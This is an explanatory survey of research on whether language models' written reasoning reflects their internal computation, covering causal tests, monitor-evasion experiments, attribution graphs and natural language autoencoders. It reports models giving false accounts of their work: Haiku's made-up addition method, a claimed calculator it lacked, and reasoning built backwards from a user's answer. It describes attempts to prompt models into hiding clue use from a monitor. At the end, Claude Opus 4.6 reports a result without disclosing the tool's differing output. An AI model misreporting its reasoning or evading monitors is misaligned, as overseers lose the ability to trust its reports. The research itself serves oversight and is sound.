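A 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment from the subject's point of view. An experimenter asks you which language people speak in Paris. He then takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before the last word. If you say "French", you contradict what he made you say, and he records you as unfaithful. A larger model knows more answers outright, so it will be in this position more often.

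*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the question of whether the model needs the text from whether a wrong text constrains what it writes next. Cutting text tests the first, and planting a mistake tests the second. In Lanham and colleagues' results, the score was higher for mistakes than for cuts on all eight collections, which suggests that the model sometimes followed an error in text it could have done without.

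An edited text may be so unusual that its strangeness changes the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an open problem for every test of this kind. For *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), the researchers told the model that wrote the errors to play an "evil mathematician" and imitate the style of the preceding steps. This makes the edit look less foreign, but a wrong step in a matching style may still be one the tested model would never have taken.

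Recent tests on reasoning models, which write much longer texts, have looked for the point at which the text stops affecting the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the researchers located a point where the text so far was already enough to produce the final answer, then altered a fixed share of the numbers either before or after it, moving each up or down by 1 to 5. Corrupting the earlier part did far more damage than corrupting the later part. The later part often contained passages in which the model questioned or rechecked its answer, and these had little or no effect.

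A genuine check that finds no error doesn't change the answer, so removing the check proves little. Putting wrong numbers into it is more informative, because if the check is genuine, they should make the model doubt its answer. A passage that reads like careful double-checking late in a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model checked anything.

### Removing a step from the model's knowledge

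Deleting "Paris is in France" from the text does not delete it from the model, which can supply the missing fact itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore edited the model. *Unlearning* is further training that makes a model less likely to produce particular content. Their procedure has four steps:

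1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, they train a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely. They change only the parts of each layer that seem to store facts, and use sentences from other questions to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable.
3. They ask the altered copy the original question and have it answer at once, without writing.
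4. If the answer differs from the original one, they count the sentence as a faithful part of the explanation. One such sentence is enough for the whole chain to count as faithful.

Tutek and colleagues tried this on four small models and four question sets. Between 22% and 71% of the chains counted as faithful, depending on the model and question set. Planting mistakes in the text gave lower figures in 12 of the 16 combinations. For one Llama model on harder school science questions, for example, unlearning changed the answer for 40% of chains, while planted mistakes changed it for 16%. They infer that editing the text may underestimate faithfulness.

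Some of these changed answers are probably accidents. The researchers tested each altered copy on 20 other questions from the same collection, and on average about 3% of those answers changed too. A chain has about five sentences, and five edits with a 3% risk each would change roughly one answer in seven by chance. The true rate may be lower, because some of the other questions depended on the fact the researchers had removed. Scores on a broad exam fell by at most 0.3 points, so the edits hardly affected general ability.

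An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have reached the same answer another way, or the explanation may have been false. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also asked people to rate how well each step supported the answer, and the ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much the step affected the model's answer. This is direct evidence that readers can't pick out the important steps by judgment alone.

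Sun replaces the all-or-nothing verdict with the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. A five-step chain with two such steps scores 0.4 instead of simply counting as faithful. Sun takes a higher score to mean a more faithful chain, but an honest explanation with one decisive fact and four sentences of background would score only 0.2.

The unlearning test works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which means it did not need the text to answer them. The test therefore measures whether the text describes the knowledge the model used to answer, whereas cutting or corrupting the text measures whether the answer depends on it.

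### Why dependence and faithfulness can come apart

Cutting and corrupting test whether a model fits this diagram, in which an arrow means "influences":

question → written reasoning → answer

Nostalgebraist's essay argues that fitting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It is not necessary because the model might work like this:

written reasoning ← internal reasoning → answer

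Suppose an applicant has no income, and the bank's model decides to refuse her application before writing anything. It then writes that she has no income, and refuses. Deleting that sentence doesn't change the decision, even though the sentence is true.

Nor is it sufficient, because the model might work like this:

postcode → written argument about debt → refusal

Here the postcode leads the model to write an argument against the applicant based on her debts, then read that argument and refuse the loan. If the researchers delete the argument, the model approves the loan. The answer depends entirely on the written argument, even though it misstates why the model refused.

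Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's influence takes this route. They collected chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention it. They then combined questions and texts in ways that would not normally occur:

direct effect = P(hinted question, original text) − P(original question, original text)

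effect through the text = P(original question, text written after the hint) − P(original question, original text)

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the original question and reasoning text. If adding the hint only to the question raises the probability to 30%, the hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. If replacing only the reasoning text with text from a hinted run raises it to 50%, the effect through the text is 40 points.

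When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect through the written reasoning was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, and was often about as large as its direct effect. The direct effect usually dominated when the hint was metadata that stated the answer. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking an option, most of its effect went through the written reasoning.

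Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such chains of thought are not merely written after the fact, and that researchers should call them incomplete instead of unfaithful. The first conclusion follows from the data, but the second depends on what the reader wants to know. We would expect this result if the hint had led the model to write a one-sided argument and the model had then followed it, as in the example of the postcode and the debts. An auditor looking for the hint would have found no trace of it in the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought affected the answer.

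A closer measure of faithfulness compares what the model depends on with what the text presents as its support. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) identify the earlier steps from which each written step logically follows, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on the other earlier steps. If a fifth of all the dependence falls outside the stated support, the chain is 20% unfaithful. This score was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so accuracy cannot replace the test. However, the score counts only dependence on earlier steps, not on the question. If the question contains an application, for example, the applicant's postcode could influence every step without raising the score.

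### Does unchecked text count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation until someone has checked it causally. They require that the steps make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the stated reasons, and that the text disclose every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but no longer require it. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they defined a faithful explanation as one that is both procedurally correct and accurate. In the 2026 version, they accept that a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning faithfully, and that a text need not report every internal computation.

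Their practical concern is that people already rely on unchecked chains of thought. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook reasoning. The explanation would help a doctor verify that diagnosis, but it would not reveal that the model had copied it, and copying might give the wrong diagnosis for the next patient.

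Barez and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the standard is too strict because people rationalize too. Institutions can check a professional's account against records, but users seldom check a model's text against anything. Training can also, by design or by accident, push a model to keep its aims out of its text. Finally, researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person, so it is reasonable to demand more of models.

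The opposing case is based on how language models compute. A model runs through its layers once for each word it produces, which limits how many dependent steps it can take. For a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Nostalgebraist's essay calls the text a bottleneck because anything the model needs to carry from one stage to the next must pass through it in ordinary language. The dots did not improve accuracy, which supports this argument. Barez and colleagues cite models that did benefit from meaningless filler, but Nostalgebraist replies that this takes special training and that dots cannot carry a result forward.

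The essay also argues for consistent standards. When researchers disable a component inside a model, another component sometimes takes over its work, and nobody concludes that the first component was deceptive. The same thing may be happening when a model gives the same answer after researchers delete a sentence from its reasoning. In a related argument, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the written reasoning as a scratchpad and asking whether it contains enough information to reveal the behaviour of interest, even if it is not a full account.

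Each side is right about a different use of the written reasoning. A patient or a refused applicant needs the actual reason, which unchecked text doesn't guarantee. An overseer watching for sabotage needs only a reliable sign that something is wrong. Barez and colleagues accept that the text can help with this, and that models may rely on it for difficult tasks. Experiments still have to establish how reliable the text is when the model can't do the task without it.

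### Clues that a model cannot use without writing

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* varied how hard a hint was to use. Earlier tests gave the answer outright, so a model could use the hint without writing out any reasoning. METR wrote 131 hints, some of which took several steps to use. In one, two colleagues exchange emails about a brainteaser in which a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. The answer to the real problem is 4 more than the pasta's original length, so the model has to work out 8 + 3 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15.

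METR measured each clue's difficulty by asking each model to solve it immediately, with no reasoning. It classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The main questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the model had failed each one in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue and not from a lucky second try. Such luck is common with multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 16 of 52 right on a second try without a clue.

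METR's strict standard requires the written reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while its relaxed standard also accepts reasoning that shows every major step of working the clue out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning to work out, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

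The difference greatly affects what the result means. In METR's example, the clue reads "7 + 8 × 2". A model could write that it multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream, then add 7, and still pass the relaxed standard. The text would contain the calculation, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but give a false origin for the numbers.

A reader might still be able to tell that the model used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the reasoning, without the clue, and asked whether the answer came from solving the problem or from some clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the model could use the clue without writing out any steps. Prompt experts then spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues. One prompt had the model talk like a caveman who receives numbers from the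 trees and stars, but the resulting texts were so odd that o3 still caught them.

These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. The problems in the runs with clues were too hard for the model, while it could solve those in the other runs, so o3 may have detected the visible struggle. METR also had to instruct the models forcefully to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them, and such prompts affect the text. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with these rates would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR states that the results show only that the models did not hide their reasoning by default in many of these situations, not that they are unable to.

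Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated the same question at the same time in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). METR reports that many of the findings agree, although the two teams used different models. The DeepMind team also tried to produce unfaithful text with reinforcement learning, and studied reasoning that models wrote as part of their ordinary output. METR notes that training usually rewards such output for being informative, which could make it look more faithful than the reasoning that reasoning models write separately. Agreement between the two kinds of text therefore strengthens the case that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

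That case covers only the hard part of a decision. METR concedes that simple influences may not show up in the written reasoning, such as a protected characteristic that affects how a model reads a résumé, flattery of the user, or slightly different behaviour during tests. Evidence from inside models also supports this. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that concepts which drove a model's answer did not always appear in its text.

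A single decision can depend both on the written reasoning and on a factor the reasoning leaves out. Suppose the bank's model has to add up a dozen debts and work out the monthly repayments, which it can't do without writing. If those sums are corrupted, the decision changes. The model then has to judge whether the remaining income is "adequate" or "tight", and the postcode biases it towards "tight". That judgement takes no calculation, so it needs no written step. An overseer would find every sum in the text, each correct and necessary, but no mention of the postcode.

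## Tracing the computation inside a language model

A postcode can bias a model's judgement without appearing in its written reasoning, but the effect still has to pass through the model's activations, where researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for it. Since 2025, they have been able to draw partial diagrams of how a commercial language model gets from a prompt to its next word, and to compare these with the model's own explanation.

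### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The *attention* part carries information from one position in the text to another. The other part processes the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number. A neuron typically responds to many unrelated things rather than to a single concept, such as debt, so people can't read the model directly from its neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, in which the model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

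Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with postcode as (1, 0), debt as (0, 1) and income as (0.7, 0.7). The second neuron is active for both debt and income, so its value alone doesn't identify either. Even the pair of values is ambiguous, because (0.7, 0.7) could mean income at full strength, or postcode and debt at 0.7 each. If only a few concepts are usually present at once, income is the better guess.

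A *sparse autoencoder* automates that guess. It is an extra network that turns each activation x into a longer list of strengths h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from h. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the strengths in h)

The number λ sets how strongly training penalises using more of the list. In the example, both readings rebuild (0.7, 0.7) exactly, but income alone has a total strength of 1 and the other reading has 1.4, so training favours income alone. Researchers call the entries of h *features*, which in this section means components inside the model, not items in its input. People label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

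A sparse autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A *transcoder* instead imitates a step of processing. It takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output, also using features that are mostly inactive. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*, which behaves roughly like the original but uses units that people can often label.

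### From features to a graph

An *attribution graph* shows how the replacement model arrives at one output word for one prompt. Its nodes include the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. The weight of a link from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s → t) is its effect on the target per unit of strength. The links into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and an effect of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1, Texas accounts for two thirds of the total.

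To make these sums work, the researchers keep attention fixed as it was when the original model ran on the prompt. They also add *error nodes*, which supply any difference between the transcoder's output and the original. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this match is no evidence that the features explain the computation, because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

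Without the corrections, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. In a test that left out the easiest words, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original on about 50% of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each position. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

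A graph can also have millions of links, even for a short prompt. Software typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and people then group related features by hand. The resulting diagram greatly simplifies a substitute model, which may produce the same output as the original in a different way. The diagram is a hypothesis until an intervention on the original model confirms it. Researchers can suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the diagram.

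Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. The team considers effects on the model's output the best evidence, because their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between features.

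### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorized a link between the two cities or identified the state first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for this prompt that contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and other links run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

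The researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features left the "Dallas" features in place but made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers then traced the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with these on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

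The swap is the most convincing of these tests. Suppressing a feature can disrupt a computation in many ways, but replacing Texas with California should produce one particular word, "Sacramento", and it did. If the model had used only the memorized link, the swap should not have produced California's capital. The test doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. Some other swaps also needed much stronger injections, mostly when the replacement was not a US state.

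### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's account of its own arithmetic is the clearest case of a false self-explanation. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel routes. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

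Ameisen and colleagues confirmed that the routes are largely separate. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the features for the rough size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as expected if both last digits had been 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected if both last digits had been 6, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

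The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Haiku used it to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, by adding the volume number to a starting year ending in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers then asked Haiku for the sum and, after it answered 95, asked how it got there. It replied that it added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Yet the graph for the answer in this conversation had the same features as before. The explanation is a confabulation. The part about adding the ones is close to the truth, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but the model didn't find the tens digit the way it described.

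Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe the method taught in school, while the method it actually uses to add is whatever training happened to produce. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people explain their choices using theories they share with everyone else.

The school method and the parallel routes both give the right answer to any such sum, so changing the question could not have exposed this mistake. Researchers can distinguish the two methods only with evidence from inside the model.

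### Three chains of thought

Haiku generated its explanation of the addition only after giving the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three of Haiku's chains of thought, and all three look like ordinary calculations.

In one example, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph led from 64 to its square root, 8, as the text implied. When the researchers varied an answer suggested in the prompt, the model sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always computed the root correctly and ended with the right answer.

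In another case, the model had to find cos(23423), which it can't do directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the researchers concluded that the number was a guess. This conclusion has less support than the other two, because no intervention can confirm that a mechanism is absent. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have missed some computation, such as favouring values that cosines often take.

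The third problem was to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. It presented the 0.8 as a step towards the answer, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

Interventions on Haiku supported this account. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 = 0.8" made an answer beginning with 8 less likely, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one.

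A hint test, which changes the user's suggested answer, would have shown without any tracing that the suggestion influenced the model. Tracing also showed how the influence worked. Corrupting the written steps might have been misleading, because the final answer may well depend on the written 0.8 even though the model chose that number to fit the conclusion.

Haiku also works backwards from a planned ending when it writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, it often activates features for a word that could end it. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This result is better evidence of a general mechanism than the single cosine example, although the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

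### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the cosine example, they already had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor usually lacks. The team therefore warns that failing to find a problem this way would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

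Sometimes a graph contains so many error nodes that researchers can't trace where a response came from. This happened when Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for software that searches for passwords. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. A graph also shows only active features, so it leaves out features the model suppressed, even if the answer depends on their suppression.

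The largest gap in the early graphs was in explaining attention. They showed what information the model carried from one position to another, but not why it attended to the source position. In one example, Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model identified B as the correct option. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, so the method was weakest on the problems researchers most often use to test chains of thought. It also could not explain why Haiku attended to the user's suggested answer of 4.

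*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap four months later. An attention component, called a *head*, scores each earlier position, and the score determines how much information the head takes from it. The score can be written as a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads gave higher scores to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context required choosing an option. The team checked this by suppressing those features at option B and adding them at the other options.

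The extension still doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other positions, which matters because positions compete for attention. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so links through the neurons are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt studied.

### Feature-level studies by other groups

Research groups outside Anthropic have used similar tools to test whether a chain of thought changes a model's internal computation. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, Leiden University, 2026) tested two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school mathematics problems. One version of the prompt included three worked solutions, and the other contained only the problem. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from each version, then moved some features from runs with worked solutions into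 runs without them.

This significantly raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. Moving randomly chosen features also helped, which suggests that the useful information was spread across many features.

The Leiden team's experiment shows that worked examples put the larger model into a more useful state, but not that any step it goes on to write matches its computation. The plain prompt contained no examples, and the activations came from the second layer at the last position of the input, before the model wrote any steps. The experiment therefore doesn't support the team's broader conclusion that chains of thought make reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. The team also reports that the larger model's features became easier to label, but the average score rose only from −0.013 to 0.056, on a scale where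 1 means that a label perfectly predicts when its feature is active.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used a better-matched comparison with another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each prompt contained one solved example, which included written reasoning in one prompt and only the answer in the other. They copied the outputs of attention heads from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, just before the answer. Copying one head's output at a time did little, but copying the outputs of a selected set of heads together brought the model's output closer to its output with written reasoning. Random activations did not have this effect.

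A written solution usually reaches the answer before its last sentence, so some of the moved activations may have had an effect because they already contained the answer. But activations from a different problem also had a weaker effect, which copying the answer can't explain. This suggests that written reasoning also prepares the model more generally to give an answer.

Readable patterns can mislead when researchers don't run such tests. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that feed their activations back in as intermediate steps instead of writing out their reasoning. Other researchers had found patterns in these steps that looked like a systematic search through possible paths, or like intermediate results in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models that lacked the feedback or the special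 training. Earlier researchers had similarly found meaningful-looking features in random networks.

Removing the intermediate steps reduced the arithmetic accuracy of a model called Coconut from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the steps mattered there. On puzzles about finding a path through a network, removing them hardly changed accuracy (98.0% before and 97.8% after), even though this was the task where the model's activations showed a search pattern. Someone who read only the activations would have wrongly concluded that the model's success depended on that search.

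### When several circuits fit equally well

Interventions rule out many false explanations, but more than one explanation may still fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

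The researchers first looked for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 different ways.

They then started from the two methods and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate results. To test a place, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. The California swap follows the same logic. With only two candidate methods, they found 159 placements that passed perfectly, some for each method. In networks this small, when one explanation passes a swap test, a rival may pass it too.

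Adding neurons made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons for each function. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

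Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so we don't know how far the result applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

The problem matters less if an explanation is only needed to predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which one group warned that interventions can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Another group replied that the resulting explanation was still useful for prediction and control. That reply may satisfy a developer, but an auditor needs to know what the model normally does. She can more safely rely on a coarse claim that the rival explanations share. Competing explanations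 of the Dallas example could differ on which features do what and still all include a step in which the model represents Texas before answering Austin.

### When the test changes the mechanism

An intervention can also make a model compute its answer in a new way. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, the written steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one number in a step, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the model's next result changed accordingly.

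Averaged over the steps, it did so in 39.3% of cases. When the researchers let it continue writing, it explicitly corrected the error in about three quarters of a sample of 60 continuations that they labelled by hand. The 39.3% figure therefore may not support the usual conclusion that the model makes little use of its written steps.

They therefore tested whether detecting the error had changed which parts of the text the model attended to. On the second addition in each text, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered runs on other problems, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other altered runs, used as a control, the rate was 14.7%. Apparently the model normally relies on this written number but uses other information when the number appears wrong.

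This weakens the earlier evidence from corrupted chains of thought, because a model that keeps its answer after an edit may have been using the text until the edit made it stop. How large the effect is in general is uncertain, since the study covers one easy task and most other steps showed a weaker pattern. The 73.3% is also not the model's normal rate, because the forced attention prevented it from reacting as it usually would.

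Anthropic's tests of its graphs also keep attention fixed during an intervention. This prevents the same kind of compensation, which helps show how the model produced its original answer. But the result may not predict what the model would do if its attention could change. Kamath and colleagues found signs of compensation in Haiku when they tried to stop it from repeating a name from earlier in the prompt. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they had to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head attends to it instead.

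### The tools in 2026

Outside researchers can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose internals are public. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The method now takes fewer computing resources for small models. Researchers used the open library described in *CLT-Forge* (2026) to train transcoders for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters in 17 hours, on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b, which accepts images, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit from each graph.

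Tracing a long chain of thought still takes a lot of computation, because each graph explains only one output word. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by tracing only a few words per sentence. They choose words that the model was uncertain about and that, if replaced, would change the rest of the sentence or what follows it. Their program condenses the resulting graphs into a map of how the sentences relate to one another inside the model. It then makes a second map from the model's representation of the written sentences, and gives the chain a lower faithfulness score the more the two maps differ.

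The score identified unfaithful chains better than earlier detectors on four sets of examples. However, the labels in those examples are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, not on a known internal mechanism. The detector compares two summaries of the model's activations, and a difference between them does not show which step is false. It could help an overseer choose which chains to examine, but the overseer would still need an intervention to establish what produced the answer.

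Anthropic's team is still working on more basic questions. *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May includes preliminary work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour when strengthened. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the team published in July, reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them, according to the summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Haiku's addition would fit this account if its parallel routes are part of the automatic processing, because the model could not report them and would describe the method taught in school instead.

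## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

An attribution graph takes a lot of expert work and explains only one output word. In May 2026, Anthropic published a quicker method, the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation directly into a few sentences of English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Anyone can read these sentences, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

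### From activation to text and back

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't train a model on correct examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead score a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. They use three copies of the same language model:

1. The *target model* reads a text as usual, and the researchers record an activation h from one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through.
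2. The *verbalizer* receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only those passages and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.

Training changes the verbalizer and the reconstructor, but not the target model, to make this quantity as small as possible:

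loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor can learn by supervised learning, because the correct output is h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when its description leads to a smaller error.

The team reports the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

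If guessing the mean activation every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The fraction measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code, in which nonsense words stand for particular numbers, and still score well. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved.

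One remedy is a *warm start*. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses when given the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the guesses. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Without it, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word.

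The other remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the style learned in the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training then maximizes

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × D

where D measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01 for Qwen3-8B, an open model.

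The remedies seem to work. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, which would not happen if the information were in a code. Denamganaï found much the same with a released autoencoder for another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). When an outside model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2% as far as it would if the description were replaced with one of a different activation. But about one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

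The warm start and the penalty keep the text fluent but don't make it accurate. The warm start may make confabulation more likely, because the verbalizer learns to write about a model's thoughts by imitating another model's guesses.

### The rigged calculator

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, despite instructions to report results accurately. The answer was correct, but the user would have thought it came from the tool.

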